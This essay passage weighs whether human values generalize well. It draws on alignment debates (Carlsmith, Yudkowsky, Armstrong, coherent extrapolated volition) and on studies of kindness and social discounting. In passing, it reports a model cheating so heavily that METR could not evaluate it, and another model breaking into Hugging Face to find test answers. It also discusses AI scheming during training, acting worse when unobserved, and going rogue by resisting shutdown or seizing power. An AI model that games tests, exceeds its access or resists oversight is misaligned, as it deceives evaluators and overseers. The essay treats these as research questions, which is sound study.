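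The skeptic explained the anthropologist's success differently. People have always needed others to keep any influence, so anyone could predict that they would come to value what helped them keep it, including kindness to their group. An observer can't use that method to predict what an agent will value if its influence is already secure.

Predictable values also needn't be good ones. An observer who had foreseen factory farming would have been right about human nature, but the pigs would still have suffered. People's values can also improve in ways nobody expected, as when someone reads a book and gives up meat. Predictability matters to engineers mainly because they have to know what values an AI will have before they switch it on.

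### Today's language models

The shopkeeper looks much worse next to a language model, which can set out the pigs' side of the case in seconds when asked about factory farming. The commenter who told Byrnes that morality toward strangers and animals comes largely from culture and explicit reasoning also said he would rather have the world ruled by a being with the morality of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, than by a randomly selected human. But he thought neither was good enough, and that people would eventually need to create minds far more saintly than any living person.

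Another participant guessed that if Byrnes thought about a moral question for a day, his answer would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's. But the participant thought it would probably be bad to let a model so poorly aligned control the future. Byrnes considered today's models basically fine and credited imitation for that. He expected reinforcement learning to influence later models more and more. He also expected competition to favor AIs that are aggressive and willing to bend rules, because others will try to manipulate any AI that works on its own.

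These comparisons usually set a model's answers against people's behavior. The shopkeeper would also condemn the sheds if somebody asked her, but she eats the pork because she likes it and it's cheap. A language model doesn't eat, so it would give up nothing by acting on the same judgment. A fairer comparison would look at how models behave when they have something to gain, such as success at a task. One commenter pointed out in 2026 that METR, a group that tests AI models, had failed to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. A more capable model had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to find the answers to a test. Such models can presumably explain why cheating is wrong, so they too can state a principle they don't follow.

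The persona selection model, a theory from February 2026, suggests one reason for the resemblance. It holds that a language model first learns to imitate the many kinds of people in its training text, and that later training mostly selects which of these characters it plays. One supporter inferred that a model's values should generalize about as widely as people's own, and that the model should become unsure in situations no human society has faced. He also argued that humans evolved to want a reputation as reliable partners and to cut corners when they feel sure nobody will find out, so characters copied from humans should also behave less reliably when nobody is watching.

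If he is right, a language model isn't an independent baseline. Comparing the shopkeeper with a model means comparing her with a character drawn from human writing, and people find it easier to criticize factory farms in writing than to stop buying from them.

Stuart Armstrong, whose idea of model splintering came up earlier, instead uses human generalization as the standard. In posts from 2026, he proposes building AIs that can be shown to generalize human values at least as well as any human would. He thinks people generalize values in roughly three steps. They notice that a situation is unfamiliar, pick out the concepts that matter in it, and weigh those concepts to reach a verdict. He considers language models good at weighing concepts but poor at choosing them.

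Armstrong's example comes from a story about Plato, who is said to have defined man as a featherless biped. Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong asked Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable about a version in which Diogenes grips a small, pale fellow by the neck and argues that he is too stupid to be human. The model concluded that the fellow was clearly human. Its answer mentioned the similarity to the old story and even recommended using a chicken instead, but did not raise the possibility that the fellow was a chicken.

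A critic thought this was unfair, because people at the scene could see the bird while the model had only a few misleading words. Armstrong accepted that a system that described scenes well could solve this problem, but expected such descriptions to fail elsewhere. His example shows that a model can reason well from a bad description, but not that people do better when given only the same words.

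Armstrong also explains why values are harder to generalize than facts. He calls a set of features useful for a goal if an agent that plans well using those features also achieves the goal well. In Pac-Man, for instance, the score is enough to define a goal, but a player also has to know about the rest of the game to score well. An agent needs new features when its picture of the world changes. Scientists could drop vitalism, the idea of a special life force, once it stopped explaining anything, but an AI whose goal is to prevent suffering can't drop the concept of suffering. It has to work out what the concept now covers, and no experiment will show whether it got this right.

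The shopkeeper fails at the second of Armstrong's three steps. The label on the tray gives the weight, the price and the date, and she chooses sensibly among these without thinking about the pig. An AI that generalized concern for animals exactly as well as she does would do the same. Armstrong's standard is therefore demanding only where people are good at noticing what matters. He acknowledges part of this problem when he says that some people have bad values and that an AI aligned with them would be harmful.

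*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* objects to using today's models as evidence at all. It is concerned with systems that can quietly plot toward real-world outcomes they want, and it says the only known examples are humans and some groups of humans. Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often count evidence from today's models only when it is bad. If a chatbot's strange outburst shows that alignment is hard, good behavior in unfamiliar situations should count as some evidence that it's easier. This seems fair, though we can't learn much from either kind of evidence about what a model would do if it could safely ignore its developers.

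### When imperfect values are good enough

To decide whether the shopkeeper's values generalize well enough, we need a threshold, which depends on the job. A comparison only ranks her against something else. She could care about animals more consistently than nearly anyone alive and still be the wrong person to write the rules for hen cages, or she could do worse than most people and still be safe to leave a spaniel with.

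Carlsmith argues that the threshold for a safe AI is lower than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. He accepts that if a superintelligence pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal extremely hard, the result would be roughly worthless to humans. He would therefore build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to "go rogue", for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power, rather than one to be trusted with the whole future. Such an AI has to refuse only in the situations it actually meets. If its motives are alien, it will behave strangely on some inputs, but those inputs may never occur, and the behavior may not be dangerous.

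Carlsmith thinks refusing to go rogue is more like sorting photographs of cats than creating the most catlike image possible. A classifier can sort the photographs well enough despite weaknesses that people don't share. Its concept of a cat would have to be much more accurate if someone used it to create the most catlike image, because the search would tend to find any flaw in the concept. Similarly, an honest person rules out dishonest acts and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest act available.

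He also imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs in some other cases. The AI may still be safe if the two concepts also match in the new cases that matter. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, might disagree about a bizarre hypothetical, but that is no reason to expect Bob to lie in an unusual situation where you would trust Sally.

The shopkeeper's concern for animals is a bit like schmonesty. It matches the vet's concern when the animals are dogs, cats or injured birds, but not when they are pigs or hens. Someone who leaves a spaniel with the shopkeeper for a week will probably never encounter the difference, but a government that asked her to regulate farms would encounter it every day.

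Carlsmith admits several limits to the argument. An AI, unlike a cat classifier, might behave well in training because it is scheming. Developers also have to move the AI from situations where it can't do serious harm to ones where it can, and they can't safely test it in the dangerous ones beforehand. Some AIs will need long-term goals, such as making money over ten years, and they may find a harmful way to reach them that no prohibition covers.

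The AI must also be far more reliable than an image classifier. A classifier that makes one mistake in 10,000 pictures would be excellent. An AI with the same failure rate and 10,000 opportunities to cause a catastrophe would have about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one, if its failures were independent. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, it could fail only about once in a million opportunities. Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, partly because developers can limit their opportunities and use the well-behaved copies to deal with the few that go wrong. He calls the prospect of relying on alien motives in more powerful systems "extremely scary" and wants people to try very hard to avoid it.

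In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that practically every choice would be extreme for a superintelligence, because it would have options that no human or AI has ever had. Nearly everything people eat today would likewise have been extreme to their ancestors. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable, because developers might increase an AI's intelligence only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at its new level before giving it any.

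Factory farming supports Yudkowsky and Soares on this point. When people moved animals into sheds, they changed what shoppers find in the supermarket every week, so shoppers' sympathy was tested routinely, not in a rare situation they might never face. There was no earlier trial period in which anyone could have discovered that this sympathy depended on seeing the animal.

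## By whose standards a changed value counts as preserved

Suppose the shopkeeper reads about pig farms and gives up pork. Her vet thinks she has finally extended her concern for animals to the ones she had overlooked. Her brother, who raises pigs, thinks she has replaced a sensible fondness for pets with something sentimental. They agree about what she eats and why she gave up pork, but whether her old value grew or a new one replaced it depends on who is judging, and watching what she eats for another ten years wouldn't settle it.

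### Four judges and a lost faith

At least four judges could decide whether a changed value counts as preserved: the person after the change, the person before it, other people whom the change affects, and an idealized version of the person who has full information and has thought everything through.

Consider Agnes, who gives a tenth of her income to her parish and visits the sick because she believes God asks it of her. Then she stops believing in God. She still gives away a tenth, but most of it now buys malaria nets for families abroad, and she still visits the sick but no longer prays with them.

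Agnes at fifty thinks her charity survived and may even have improved, since she now helps people for their own sake.

Agnes at thirty would have been appalled. She saw charity as a way of loving God, so giving without faith would have looked to her like a habit that had lost its point. But her answer depends on the question. If someone had asked her at thirty what she would want to do with her money if she ever lost her faith, she might well have said she hoped to keep giving it away.

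The people affected disagree with one another. Poor families in the parish get less, families abroad get more, and a widow on the Thursday round misses the prayers. They mostly judge what Agnes does and can't easily tell whether she does it from love or guilt. But one advantage of their judgments over hers is that they don't change just because she has changed her mind.

Idealized Agnes knows whether God exists. If God exists, she has her faith back and regards her last few years as a mistake. If not, she would have lost her faith at thirty if she had known that then. Either way, part of the disagreement between the younger and older Agnes is about a fact. Idealized Agnes sounds like the best judge of the four, but nobody can ask her, and knowing all about God wouldn't necessarily tell her how to divide her money between the parish and the nets.

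### Why nearly everyone passes their own test

*Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems influence what people want, makes the later self a judge. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if we go only by the preferences people express along the way, we favor their earlier or momentary selves. It therefore defines a quantity

*D*(*τ*; *θ*),

which is how dissatisfied a person is with the course *τ* that things have taken, looking back with her final preferences *θ*. The aim is to keep *D* below some tolerance. Agnes at fifty has no regrets, so her *D* is zero.

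Now suppose a cult had recruited her instead and slowly turned her into someone who gladly gives everything to its leader. Looking back with her final preferences, she has no regrets either, so *D* is again zero. *D* alone can't distinguish the two lives, because whatever changed Agnes also changed the preferences used to judge the change.

Joe Carlsmith, who defended imperfect AI motives in the previous section, makes the same point about people who endorse the process that formed them. If someone could brainwash him into wanting only paperclips, they could probably also make him see the brainwashing as an awakening.

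People sometimes fall short of their own standards. A smoker may wish he didn't want cigarettes, and many people regret decades of their lives. So the claim that humans generalize their values well by their own lights has a little content. But it rules out only the cases in which people end up at odds with themselves, so a contented cult member still counts as a success.

The same thing can happen to a whole society. A society might answer 100 yes-or-no moral questions, with each generation reversing five answers picked at random from those that nobody has reversed yet. After twelve generations, 60 answers have changed. People in the twelfth generation judge that the founders were right about 40 questions, the founders' children about 45, their grandchildren about 50, and so on up to their own parents, at 95. They see steady moral progress, although the changes were random. The founders,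 if they could look ahead, would see an equally steady decline.

### Ra and slavery

The ancient Egyptian from the discussion of Byrnes's work, who would condemn modern people for neglecting the sun god Ra, is in the founders' position. If she brings offerings because she thinks the sun might not rise without them, she would stop once she learned astronomy, but she would still want the sun to rise. As with the phonograph listener, her belief would have changed and her value would not. But she may love Ra for himself, as she loves her father. Then in learning astronomy she would lose someone she loved, and no fact about the sun determines what she should care about instead. Modern people might tell her she is better off without an illusion, but she might answer that they are judging by the standards of people who can no longer revere anything in the sky.

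Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) takes the long acceptance of slavery as a warning that some ordinary practice today may horrify our descendants. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He also doesn't want to give earlier people a veto over later values. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists among them might be glad that slavery was gone, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. He expects that even a very good future would contain something that shocks people now. People judging a change by the standards they held before it would therefore block real improvements along with corruptions.

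Unlike the worship of Ra, slavery was rejected by some of the people living under it. Those who found it acceptable were mostly not slaves, and enslaved people ran away and revolted without needing twenty-first-century values. Their judgment avoids the circularity because it comes neither from the slaveholders nor from descendants who grew up with abolition.

Relying on the judgment of the people who suffered doesn't fully solve the problem. Someone can object to being a slave without objecting to slavery, and some freed Romans bought slaves of their own. A slaveholder who lost his slaves was also affected, and we need a moral view to say that his loss counts for less than their freedom. But hardly anyone today would reject that view, and it assumes much less than the claim that modern morality is right about everything. By the standard of the people who suffered, ordinary human sympathy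 failed for a very long time, even if slaveholders thought well of themselves.

### Humans as the only source

The commenter who said in the 2025 exchange that everything depends on what "generalize" means also argued that humans are the only valid source of how human values should extend. If a person's values don't yet cover a new case, nothing outside humanity can legitimately decide it. On this view, humanity as a whole can't be wrong about how its values should extend, just as the metal bar in Paris that once defined the meter couldn't be longer or shorter than a meter.

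The commenter conceded, though, that people taken in isolation don't determine how their values should extend, because there are many ways to "run" a human forward, that is, to let someone go on living, learning and thinking. The commenter thought the core of the problem was finding the most natural of these ways, and suspected it would have to start from one particular person at one particular time, not from a mixture of people.

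Pressman disagreed with the thesis itself. He regards human values as a pattern of judgments that exists apart from any individual, so something other than a human brain could continue it. He pointed to Yudkowsky's proposal to work out what people would want without running human minds. His opponent answered that humans are still the authority for a program that works out what they would conclude. That seems right, but Pressman's point still holds, because something that isn't human could do the calculation.

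The concession weakens the thesis more than Pressman's objection does. Agnes might enter a convent, study philosophy or marry an atheist, and each path could produce a different version of her who approves of who she has become. "The answer comes from Agnes" leaves open which version should give the answer.

### What people would want on reflection

Yudkowsky proposes asking a better-informed version of everyone. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who wants to help Fred will see that in some sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his "volition". A person's extrapolated volition is what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person she wishes to be. Yudkowsky also wants to extrapolate how people would influence one another as they matured together. The result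 is "coherent" where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. He intended this result to guide a superintelligent AI, at least at first, since people might decide on reflection that they wanted something else.

The proposal goes beyond correcting factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but makes up the reason that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he would be horrified at himself once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

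He names three things that can make an extrapolation less trustworthy. "Spread" means that it could come out in several ways, "muddle" that it contradicts itself, and "distance" that the present person would find it hard to understand. He thinks an AI should leave options open where the spread is large. If humanity turns out not to want anything coherent, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, suggests that nearly everyone might agree on not being turned into paperclips but not on the best pizza topping.

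Philosophers had already proposed something similar for individuals. A LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of his options. Simply copying a fully informed person's desires doesn't always work. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no desire to look it up. Ideal-adviser theories, such as Peter Railton's, therefore ask what the informed self would want the actual self to want.

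David Sobel raised several objections to ideal-adviser theories in 1994. One is that a person has too many possible advisers. An idealized Agnes at thirty and an idealized Agnes at fifty may give conflicting advice. Picking one would be arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for weighing one's concerns against the other's. Sobel also argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can distort a person's judgment of another. An adviser might have to live each life in turn, forgetting the previous ones, and then remember them all at once. She might go mad, or find ordinary life so poor by comparison that she advises her actual self to die.

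crazy88 and the co-author reply with a parliament. Simulate many versions of Agnes, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and let some of them vote and bargain. This needs no amnesia, and it gives a way of combining the voices, though the outcome may depend on who gets a seat. They admit that it may be inadequate as a definition of what is good for Agnes, but think it could still help an AI to estimate what she values. This is a fair defense of the parliament as a source of advice. As a test of whether Agnes's values survived, it has the weakness that someone must first decide which Agneses are qualified to vote.

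Other critics reject the idea that there is a hidden answer to find. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) criticizes the assumption that the preferences people would have after hypothetical reflection express human values more truly than the messy ones they have now. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that people build their ethics on a shared human core. If that is right, extrapolating the values of people from different cultures might reveal nothing in common. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes designing AI to support human flourishing, doesn't assume that flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. These are good reasons to doubt that reflection leads everyone to the same values, but weaker reasons to trust the preferences people have at any given time, since for most of history those included keeping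 slaves.

### Carlsmith's objections

Yudkowsky gave some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes that more knowledge would correct. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since each side of a feud wants the other to lose, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce each other.

Carlsmith doesn't think this is enough. Some of his friends would be content with a future in which people have the same blissful experience again and again, or live in simulations without knowing it. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would lose nearly everything worth having. They might agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls the assumption that they would a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". It is a claim about human psychology that nobody has tested.

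His other objection is that there are many ways to idealize someone. We can't check whether making a person wiser has preserved their values by consulting a list of those values in their brain, because no such list exists. The idealization is supposed to create one from a muddle of feelings, habits and principles.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favorite world is full of light bouncing around tiny machines. It tells him that this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has become an alien with his name.

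He considers three ways to choose the right procedure and finds problems with all of them. We might pick one without consulting the person, for instance by requiring that she be fully informed. But full information doesn't determine how much weight to give a strong intuition that conflicts with an elegant principle. We might use the procedure she prefers now, but she may be torn about that too, or prefer one that would keep her ignorant forever. Or we might use the procedure she would prefer if she were idealized, but we would already need the right procedure to idealize her.

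Yudkowsky saw part of this problem in 2004, when he wrote that an extrapolation has to start from the present person's own idea of wisdom. He was willing to accept several self-consistent endpoints if life at each was good. That is reasonable for someone trying to avoid disaster, but if more than one endpoint is acceptable, reflection can't be the single standard for whether a value survived.

Carlsmith still thinks reflection can be useful. Hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake. Where his possible selves disagree, he treats them as advisers and thinks he has to decide for himself which ones to trust.

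### The same arguments in two orders

Carlsmith also worries that a person could end up with different values depending on the order in which she learns things. A toy model shows how this could happen even if she eventually learns everything.

After losing her faith, Agnes has two convictions about giving: that she should help whoever needs it most, and that she should help the people she has ties to. Each has a strength of 2. She then finds an argument for need and against ties in a book, and hears the opposite argument from a friend. Both arguments have a force of 3. An argument persuades her if its force is greater than the strength of the conviction it opposes. Once persuaded, she begins to live by the conviction it supports, makes friends who share it and takes pride in it, which raises its strength to 4.

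If she reads the book first, its argument has a strength of 3 and her conviction about ties only 2, so the book persuades her and her conviction about need rises to 4. The friend's argument against it, at 3, is then too weak to change her mind, and she sends her money abroad. If she talks to the friend first, her conviction about ties rises to 4 and the book fails to persuade her. She then gives to the parish food pantry, though she no longer attends the church.

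The two women know the same facts and have heard the same arguments, and hearing them again changes neither woman's mind. Each approves of how she reached her view and can explain what is wrong with the argument that didn't persuade her. A judge who requires full information, consistency and stability would have to pass them both.

Agnes could avoid this by not committing until she had heard both sides, but the arguments in this example are equally strong, so she would end up undecided. Waiting is also a choice of procedure, and she may not be able to wait if she has to give the money to somebody this year. Real people may be less sensitive to order than Agnes, perhaps because they notice the danger and correct for it. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but regards it as one more convenient hypothesis that needs evidence.

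### Telling growth from drift

Moral realists believe that there are objective moral facts, so they count a change in someone's values as growth if it brings her closer to those facts and as drift otherwise. Anti-realists deny that such facts exist, so they have to explain growth in terms of what people care about or would endorse.

Convergence matters to both realists and anti-realists. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes a popular argument that realism is false if some moral disagreements would persist among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about everything else. The two versions of Agnes seem to have such a disagreement. But as *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out, realists and anti-realists could agree about whether people would converge and still disagree about whether the result was true. So they can often use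 the same tests for growth, though they will disagree about what passing them proves.

The least controversial test is whether a value changed because someone corrected a factual mistake. We can check where Fred's diamond is without taking a view on what he ought to want. Honesty is a similarly uncontroversial standard. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, calls accuracy and honesty preconditions for success at almost any goal. It objects that Yudkowsky's proposal is "volitional all the way down", so an AI that followed it would deceive people if their idealized selves approved of kind lies. If Agnes lost her faith because someone showed her forged documents, both realists and anti-realists have reason to distrust the change. But the factual test doesn't help when nobody has a fact wrong, as with the book and the friend.

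Another test is whether the same process would have worked for any conclusion. The cult could have made Agnes worship its leader's rival just as easily. A realist will say that such a process can't be tracking the truth. An anti-realist thinks there is no truth to track, but can still point out that Agnes wouldn't want her values to depend on who influenced her first. The test flags some harmless cases, such as people's love for their home towns, since they would have loved other towns if they had grown up there. It also misses some worrying cases, such as a novel Carlsmith imagines that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. The novel changes readers through its content, and they are grateful afterwards.

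We can also ask whether the earlier person could have followed each step. Yudkowsky trusts an extrapolation less if it would be harder to explain to the person it started from. He would give strong weight to warnings from people's remote, incomprehensible future selves, but very little to their demands. If those selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today could grasp, that might be a reason not to destroy all the cheesecake, but not a reason to fill our lives with it. This test takes the earlier person's judgment into account without giving her a veto. It isn't sufficient, since each generation in the lottery agreed with its parents about 95 questions in 100. Each step also needs a reason that the earlier person could recognize as a reason.

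A more demanding test is whether people arrive at the same values when they start from different places or take the arguments in a different order. Realists can treat agreement like agreement among witnesses, which is good evidence unless the witnesses share a bias. For anti-realists, agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on accidents such as which book someone read first, but they have less reason to expect agreement. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* notes that ethics has many "free parameters". Even people who agree that only pleasure matters have to decide which kind of experience is best, and without moral facts there is little reason for different ways of reflecting to give the same answer. Realists shouldn't be too confident either, because false but catchy ideas could spread, or early decisions could restrict what later generations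 can choose.

Finally, a change is less worrying if the person can still reconsider it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends decision theory to agents who are unsure of their values and treat them as hypotheses to revise in a disciplined way. It finds that consulting diverse values before accepting a tradeoff improves outcomes, assuming that thinking takes almost no time or effort. Agnes can go back to church any Sunday, while the cult would try to stop her leaving. A realist will want her to stay open to changing her mind because she may be wrong. For an anti-realist, whether she should stay open depends on how sure she is. One of Carlsmith's readers argued that someone with firm convictions has something to lose by letting a process of reflection she barely understands revise them, while someone who is very unsure has almost everything to gain. By that reasoning, Agnes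 at thirty could sensibly have refused to read the books that ended her faith, just as the cult would advise its members to refuse books that might end theirs.

These tests distinguish Agnes from the cult member quite well without assuming that either religion or atheism is correct, but they don't distinguish the Agnes who buys malaria nets from the one who stocks the food pantry. Neither made a factual mistake, and both followed reasons they understood and can still change their minds. Both fail only the test of order. A realist can insist that one of them is wrong, even if nobody ever finds out which, while an anti-realist can say that both of them grew.

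## Kindness toward familiar people and how far it extends

Whether Agnes sends her money abroad or to the food pantry, she would probably still drive her sister to the hospital. The claim that human values generalize well has its best support in cases like this, and its most defensible version is:

When their situation changes in ordinary ways, most adults stay concerned for people they know more reliably than for strangers, as judged by the people who need their help.

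Ordinary changes are ones that most people go through, such as a new job, a move to another town, a smaller income or a bad week.

"Familiar" can describe the person who needs help or the setting in which they need it. The shopkeeper could meet any of these combinations:

| | Familiar setting | Unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar person** | A neighbor can't count his change in her shop | The same neighbor phones her from a foreign police station |
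| **Stranger** | A tourist can't count his change in her shop | A man collapses next to her in a foreign railway station |

Most experiments on kindness use strangers, because researchers can hire an actor to pretend to need help but can't easily stage an emergency involving a participant's friend or relative. The evidence about friends and relatives comes mainly from everyday life and from questions about hypothetical gifts. Experiments with strangers are still useful as a harder test, since people who stay decent to strangers when the setting changes probably stay kind to their friends too. Failing a stranger is much weaker evidence that someone would fail a friend.

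### Cheating children and hurried seminarians

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in apparent privacy. In one test, they collected the children's answers, secretly copied them, and returned the originals for the children to mark themselves. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), they reported that honesty on one test correlated only weakly with honesty on another, at about 0.23 on average. If half of the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.23 means that a child who was honest on the first has about a 62 percent chance of being honest on the second, compared with 50 percent if the tests were unrelated.

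Hartshorne and May kept children's conduct separate from their stated principles and did not assume that children who knew the right answer would act on it. *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1927) describes their written tests of what children believed. One item asked whether a child who can cheat without getting caught shows more good sense than one who doesn't cheat. Roger Burton reanalyzed their conduct data in 1963 and found a modest general tendency toward honesty, though he agreed that children don't divide neatly into the honest and the dishonest.

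*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) reports the best-known experiment on how a change of situation affects kindness. The subjects were 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, who might be expected to be kind. Each student prepared a short talk, either on careers for seminary graduates or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps a robbery victim whom a priest has walked past. An assistant then sent each student to another building to record the talk, telling some that they were late, some to go right over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

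Of the students with time to spare, 63 percent offered some kind of help, compared with 45 percent of the middle group and 10 percent of those who thought they were late. The groups were small, and the 10 percent was one student out of ten. Several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook didn't predict who would help.

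This experiment doesn't prove that thinking about kindness fails to make people kinder, although people often cite it as proof. Among students who were going to talk about the parable, 53 percent helped, compared with 29 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment this small would miss a real difference of that size about two times in three. Darley and Batson concluded only that reminding people of a duty to help had less influence than they would have expected.

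The students who hurried past had different reasons. Some told the interviewer that they had seen the man but didn't realize until later that he might need help. Others arrived looking anxious, apparently because they had decided not to stop. The experimenter was relying on them to be on time, so Darley and Batson thought a conflict between helping him and helping the man explained their behavior better than callousness. The difference matters to anyone relying on a person's kindness, because a student who didn't recognize the man's distress may care as much as ever, while one who recognized it and kept going cared more about something else.

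Some students helped too much. The man in the doorway, who was working for the researchers, told students that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest, but a few refused to leave or insisted on taking him for coffee, while he grew worried that the next student would arrive. Students with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to do this. The students who persisted scored highest on the researchers' scale of helping, but by the man's own account of what he needed, those who asked, listened and left had done better.

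### Whether anyone is simply kind

The philosopher John Doris used experiments like these in *Lack of Character* (2002) to argue that broad character traits are rare. He reasons that a broadly compassionate person would show compassion across a wide range of situations, including ones where it is slightly inconvenient. But far fewer people help a sick man in a doorway when they are a few minutes late, which hardly seems a good reason not to help. So few people can be broadly compassionate. Doris accepts that people have narrower traits, such as courage when sailing in rough weather with friends, which can last for years as long as the situation stays much the same. Shard theory, which emphasizes context, would lead us to expect something similar.

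The experiment with the seminarians shows that the average level of helping depends heavily on the situation. It can't show whether the same people are the kindest in every situation, because the researchers observed each student only once. Suppose Ada stops for nine strangers in ten when she has time and five in ten when she is late, while Ben stops for five in ten when he has time and one in ten when he is late. Both help much less when they are late, but Ada helps more often than Ben in both situations. A psychologist who asks whether kindness is a stable trait is asking about that constant difference, but the man in the doorway needs somebody to stop, and both Ada and Ben are less likely to do so when they are late.

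In a 2014 study, Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people in games where players can pay to benefit someone else. People who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and participants' decisions correlated with those they made about four months later. The researchers called this stable willingness to help the "cooperative phenotype". In 2017, *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* reported that cooperation was also stable across settings and over time among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States.

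A 2023 experiment, *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, put people in ten situations that tested qualities such as generosity, trust and trustworthiness. When the players were anonymous, individuals behaved consistently within and across situations, and more generous people also tended to be more trusting and trustworthy. But these more generous people weren't especially willing to punish those who failed to cooperate, which Peysakhovich and his colleagues had also found. When players could see a photograph of their partner, they cooperated more with people whose faces looked happy, attractive or trustworthy, even though those partners were no more cooperative than anyone else.

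These results are good evidence against the idea that kindness is entirely a matter of circumstances. They don't refute Doris, though, because a person can be more cooperative than her neighbors in every game and still walk past a sick man when she is late. Games are also more alike than the situations people meet in life. A player usually knows exactly what each choice will cost her and how much it will help the other person, and she can't overlook that she has a choice, as some of the hurried seminarians did. So the games mostly measure what people do after they notice that someone could use their help, and in a new situation they may not notice.

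### How concern falls with distance

The shopkeeper would probably lend her sister more than she would lend a customer. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin measured this kind of difference in *Social Discounting* (2006) by asking people how much money they would give up so that someone else could receive $75. The more socially distant the other person was, the less they would give up.

In the usual version of this task, participants imagine a list of 100 people, with their closest friend or relative at number 1 and a distant acquaintance at number 100. They then choose between money for themselves and a larger amount for someone on the list. Their choices fit the equation

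*v* = *V* / (1 + *kN*),

where *V* is the amount the other person would receive, *N* is that person's place on the list, and *v* is the most the chooser would give up to provide it. The constant *k* measures how quickly generosity falls with distance. *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network* gives the example of choosing between 40 dollars for oneself and 55 dollars for person 25. Someone who finds these equally attractive has a *k* of 0.015, because 55 / (1 + 0.015 × 25) = 40.

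Suppose the shopkeeper has a *k* of 0.05. She would give up about 71 dollars to give 75 dollars to the person at number 1, 50 dollars to do the same for the person at number 10, and 12.50 for the person at number 100. Her generosity falls quickly among the people she knows best and then levels off.

The leveling off matters a lot for people far down the list. *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* explains that Jones and Rachlin also tried an exponential curve, in which generosity falls by the same proportion with each step, but it fit their data less well. An exponential curve that also passed through 50 dollars at number 10 would fall to only about 1.30 dollars at number 100. The actual pattern is more encouraging, since people still put some value on a gift to someone they barely know.

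Upbringing seems to affect how steep the curve is. *What Makes You Generous?* compared people in China who grew up in the countryside with people who grew up in cities. Both groups were less generous to more distant people, but the curve fitted to each group's average choices had a *k* of about 0.044 for the rural group and 0.074 for the urban group. At number 100, the rural group would give up about 19 percent of the undiscounted value and the urban group about 12 percent. The study can't show that growing up in the countryside caused the difference, but the difference is a reason not to treat any one value of *k* as human nature.

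These curves describe how much people say they would give at one moment. They don't show whether the shopkeeper would still give up 71 dollars for her sister after a move, a quarrel or a bad year. They also don't cover strangers, because person 100 is an acquaintance. If we extended the shopkeeper's curve to the eight-billionth person, with *k* at 0.05, it would predict that she would give up less than a millionth of a dollar, yet many people donate to strangers abroad.

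The choices are usually imaginary, too. Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011) note in *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* that real rewards in laboratories are typically smaller than those in ordinary life, and that large laboratory rewards are almost always hypothetical. An imaginary gift costs nothing and lets people present themselves as generous. Even if people treated a few real dollars like a few imaginary ones, we still wouldn't know what they would do with a month's real wages.

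Generosity to close friends may also be partly self-interested. *Delaying rewards has greater effect on altruism when the beneficiary is socially distant* cites Rachlin and Jones's suggestion that a gift to someone close is more likely to benefit the giver, because the two share interests. Money that the shopkeeper gives her sister may pay for a holiday they take together. The same study confirmed that generosity falls more steeply with social distance when the sums are larger.

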